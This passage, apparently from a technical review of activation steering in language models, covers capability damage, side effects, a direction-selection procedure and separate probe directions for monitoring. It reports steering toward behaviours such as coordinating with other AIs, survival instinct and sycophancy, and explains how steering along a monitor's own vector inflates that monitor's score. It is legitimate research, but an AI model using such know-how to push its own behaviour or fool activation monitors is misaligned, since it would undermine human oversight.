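Damage is the drop in performance on other tasks when the model is steered at the strength intended for use. Estimates range from negligible to severe. According to Braun's review, adding or subtracting a mean difference once lowered a Llama 2 model's MMLU score by only a couple of percentage points. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one way of steering a 70-billion-parameter Llama model toward honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, while another kept it within about 3 points of the unsteered model's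 score.

The damage from steering depends heavily on which tokens are steered. The method that lost 16 points intervened on every token that scored below an honesty threshold, and ordinary neutral text in that model scored below it. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that when the best competing methods steered every token, the model's MMLU answers turned into fragments of web addresses. A damage test should therefore steer the same tokens as the planned application.

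A steered model can still write fluently after losing other abilities. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), steering that made models reason more by logical form left fluency largely unchanged at the best steering strengths, but accuracy on factual questions fell sharply, while formal logic often held up better. Benchmarks can also make the damage look worse than it is. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates hidden states, largely preserved accuracy, but some scores fluctuated because steering changed the format of the answers.

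Steering also changes behaviours that ability tests don't cover. Ong and colleagues steered toward each of about 50 behaviours along its mean-difference direction and had a language model score the output on 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Steering toward one behaviour significantly changed roughly 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects, so answer length and detail are worth checking for any concept.

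Cosines between directions don't reliably predict these effects, explaining at most 23% of the variation. In one Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't predict these opposite effects. A low cosine with the refusal direction was also no evidence that steering wouldn't affect refusal.

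Setting a limit on the loss for each important ability is safer than averaging the losses. In Yang and colleagues' larger model, A-PSR had an average loss of 0.12 over eleven measures, each scored from 0 to 1. The same average could result from a loss of 0.12 on every measure, or from a complete loss on one measure and a loss of 0.03 on each of the other ten.

### A selection procedure

The criteria can be applied in order of how much compute they need, so that the most demanding tests cover only a few directions. Measures such as agreement between pairs can help identify promising concepts beforehand, but they can't determine which λ to use.

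1. Divide the data into an estimation set, a selection set and a confirmation set, keeping all examples about the same question together. Before steering, fix the measure of behaviour, the side effect at which to compare directions, the smallest gain worth having, and the acceptable loss on each important ability.
2. Compute w_λ for values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ and add Δμ. If the best AUROC is near chance, change the layer.
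3. Estimate every direction from disjoint halves of the estimation set. Discard those with an average cosine below some minimum, such as 0.5.
4. Steer on the selection set and find the λ with the largest effect at the fixed side effect. Discard directions that do no better than the random and shuffled-label controls, and treat any direction within one standard error of the best as tied with it.
5. Steer on the confirmation set with the tied directions, Δμ and the controls. Check that the effect has the right sign, grows steadily with strength and still exceeds the controls.
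6. Test the remaining directions for transfer and for damage to other abilities.

The standard error in step 4 is for the difference between two directions' effects on the same questions. It can be estimated by resampling the questions with replacement many times, recomputing the difference each time, and taking the standard deviation of those differences. It is usually much smaller than the standard error of either effect alone, because similar directions tend to have large effects on the same questions.

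If several directions remain, the one that does the least damage is preferable. If they do similar damage, the next criterion is stability across disjoint samples. After that, Δμ is a sensible default because others can reproduce it without knowing λ or how to scale it. AUROC should break a tie only when the same vector also has to detect the concept.

No direction qualifies if every direction is unstable, if none beats the controls on the confirmation set, or if the damage exceeds its limit before the effect is large enough to be useful. Sadeghi and Becker found an example in two late layers of Gemma. The best direction for truthfulness on the first half of the held-out data moved the answers the wrong way on the second half, by 0.022 and 0.028. Δμ moved them the right way by about 0.03, but this was less than a tenth of its effect at the main layer. For those two late layers, it would be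 sensible to report that no tested direction steers truthfulness usefully.

A direction can also pass every test and still be worse than a prompt. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the methods that altered hidden states and expressed concepts more strongly than prompting all had a larger average loss on the other measures. They still consider steering useful because its strength is adjustable and some methods can produce stronger effects than prompting.

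### The procedure applied to truthfulness in Llama

In Sadeghi and Becker's grid of six directions for truthfulness at layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, detection was best at λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.960. At 10τ, the AUROC was lower by 0.0065, with a standard error of 0.0023. The loss is therefore real, and someone choosing by accuracy would pick τ.

The loss is also small. It is equivalent to the gap between the classes shrinking by 4%, from about 2.48 to 2.38 standard deviations, while the steering effect rises from 21% to 74% of that of Δμ. Steering makes the true answer more likely relative to the most likely false one by about 7% at τ, 28% at 10τ and 40% at 100τ.

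The largest effect was 0.333, at 100τ. The effect for Δμ was 0.0003 smaller, with a standard error of 0.0063, so the two are tied and 10τ is eliminated. The second half of the held-out data confirms the tie, with effects of 0.310 for 100τ and 0.312 for Δμ.

When all 13 penalties and Δμ were compared, 316τ was the only direction within one standard error of the best. But the penalty chosen on the first half of the data beat Δμ by only 1% on the second half. A gap of one standard error is weak evidence that two directions differ, so the procedure also needs a minimum worthwhile gain, such as Sadeghi and Becker's 10%.

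For control, the choice is therefore between 100τ, 316τ and Δμ, and Δμ is the natural default if the damage tests show no difference between them. If the same vector also had to detect false statements, 100τ would be the better choice, because AUROC falls as the direction approaches Δμ. These data aren't enough to complete the procedure, because Sadeghi and Becker estimated each direction only once, which leaves its stability unknown, and ran the comparison with random directions for "I don't know" replies rather than for truthfulness.

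### Cost, overfitting and the choice of measure

Behavioural tests take more compute than an AUROC. Ong and colleagues generated 1,920 texts for each direction, using 96 prompts with five strengths and four samples each, or about 128,000 texts per model. Choosing λ for one concept doesn't require that many. Sadeghi and Becker scored the likelihood of fixed answers, which requires no generated text, and their full run on three models took about 24 hours, with each job using two large GPUs. Using six directions instead of fourteen changed the ratio of the chosen direction's effect to that of Δμ by at most 0.08. Tests that generate text can wait until two or three directions are left.

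Forecasts can also help identify harmful side effects. Ong and colleagues trained probes for all 67 behaviours and a linear map from the steered layer to a later one, using at most about 2,000 unsteered texts per model. For each direction, they passed the push through the map and scored the result with the probes. For the tenth of side effects predicted to be strongest, they got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecasts are accurate enough to help decide which side effects to test first, but the tests are still necessary.

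A more serious objection is that choosing a direction by its steering effect can overfit. If 14 directions were equally good and their measured effects had independent errors, the best-scoring one would appear about 1.7 standard errors better than average by luck. Neighbouring values of λ give similar directions, so the real bias is smaller, but the effect measured on the selection set is still too optimistic. The confirmation set corrects for this bias but not for peculiarities shared by the whole dataset, which is why the transfer test needs different data.

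Small test sets make the problem worse. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a probe and the mean difference on six behaviours in a Llama model, with 50 prompts for each. The success rate is the rise in the share of answers showing the desired behaviour.

| Behaviour | Probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
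| Coordinating with other AIs | 24% | 38% |
| Refusal | 32% | 34% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 16% |
| Survival instinct | 10% | 14% |
| Preferring quick rewards | 8% | 2% |
| Accepting correction | 14% | 14% |

Even the largest gap, 14 points, is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two rates as independent proportions, each from 50 prompts. Reducing the standard error from 9 points to 3 would take about 450 prompts. Zhao and colleagues also report that removing noise from both vectors usually helped. But they compared the best of four settings with a single baseline on the same prompts, which favours the cleaned vectors.

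The result can also depend on the measure of behaviour or damage. Yang and colleagues found that different measures of damage ranked the methods differently, and that the rate of needless refusals had weak or negative correlations with most of the others. To test whether the advantage of prompting depended on how the measures were weighted, they drew a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them, but in only 89–92% when the weights were concentrated on a few measures. Scores from language models add uncertainty. In the validation that Yang and colleagues cite for their scoring method, the model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, and human ratings correlated with each other at 0.57.

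Accuracy has the same problem, because it also depends on scoring choices. When Sadeghi and Becker scored every token and kept the highest score, instead of reading only the last token, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. The best protection is to derive the measure from the intended use, fix it in advance, and repeat the final comparison with a second measure. If the two measures favour different directions, the choice depends on which measure is closer to the intended use, and the report should give both results.

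### Separate directions for monitoring and control

If the direction is only for monitoring, it should be chosen for accuracy. A monitor doesn't change the hidden state, so steering effect and damage are irrelevant, and noise cancellation is an advantage. Accuracy should be measured at an acceptable false-alarm rate on held-out text similar to what the monitor will be used on, because a high AUROC on other text may not carry over. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* warns that steering vectors are unreliable as monitors on data unlike their source data.

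Some behaviours can be monitored but not steered. Ong and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 67 behaviours but found working steering directions for only 47 to 52, depending on the model. Only 37 to 46 of the probes per model met their accuracy standard, an AUROC of at least 0.76 in at least five of six kinds of prompt.

A system that both monitors and steers may need two directions, one to decide when to intervene and one to intervene, as in the test that used a probe to select questions for "I don't know" steering. Sadeghi and Becker also tried selecting questions by the entropy of the first answer token, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word. For both methods, they set the threshold so that it would flag about 10% of the questions the model answered correctly. The table compares each method with steering every question. It shows how much "I don't know" replies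 increased for uncertain errors, which is the intended effect, and for questions the model had answered correctly, which is a side effect.

| Model | Probe: gain kept | Probe: cost paid | Entropy: gain kept | Entropy: cost paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 65% | 33% | 90% | 46% |
| Qwen | 84% | 29% | 76% | 43% |
| Gemma | 95% | 80% | 98% | 80% |

Selecting questions kept a larger share of the gain than of the loss in every case, although Gemma's loss was only four or five questions. Neither selector was consistently better, so the monitor doesn't have to be a direction. The threshold also needs testing on ordinary text, because the 16-point loss on MMLU came from a threshold that failed on neutral text.

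Using one vector for both monitoring and control causes another problem. If the monitor reads the same layer after a push of length *a*, its score rises by *a* times the cosine between the two vectors. With a single vector, the cosine is 1, so the score rises by the full *a* even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Using separate vectors with a lower cosine reduces this direct effect, and reading the hidden state before the push avoids it.

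The difference between the two kinds of vector also matters when moving them to another model. Suppose a linear map M approximately converts model B's hidden states into model A's, so that h_A ≈ Mh_B + b. A probe w for model A then gives the score

wᵀh_A ≈ (Mᵀw)ᵀh_B + wᵀb

so the corresponding probe for model B is Mᵀw. A push has to go through a map in the opposite direction, from A to B. When Sadeghi and Becker used the correct map to move probes into Gemma, the probes kept 86–91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the map meant for pushes, they kept at most 17%. Gemma's mean difference had 62–81% of the effect of the other models' own mean differences when moved as a push, but between −13% and 7% when moved as a probe.
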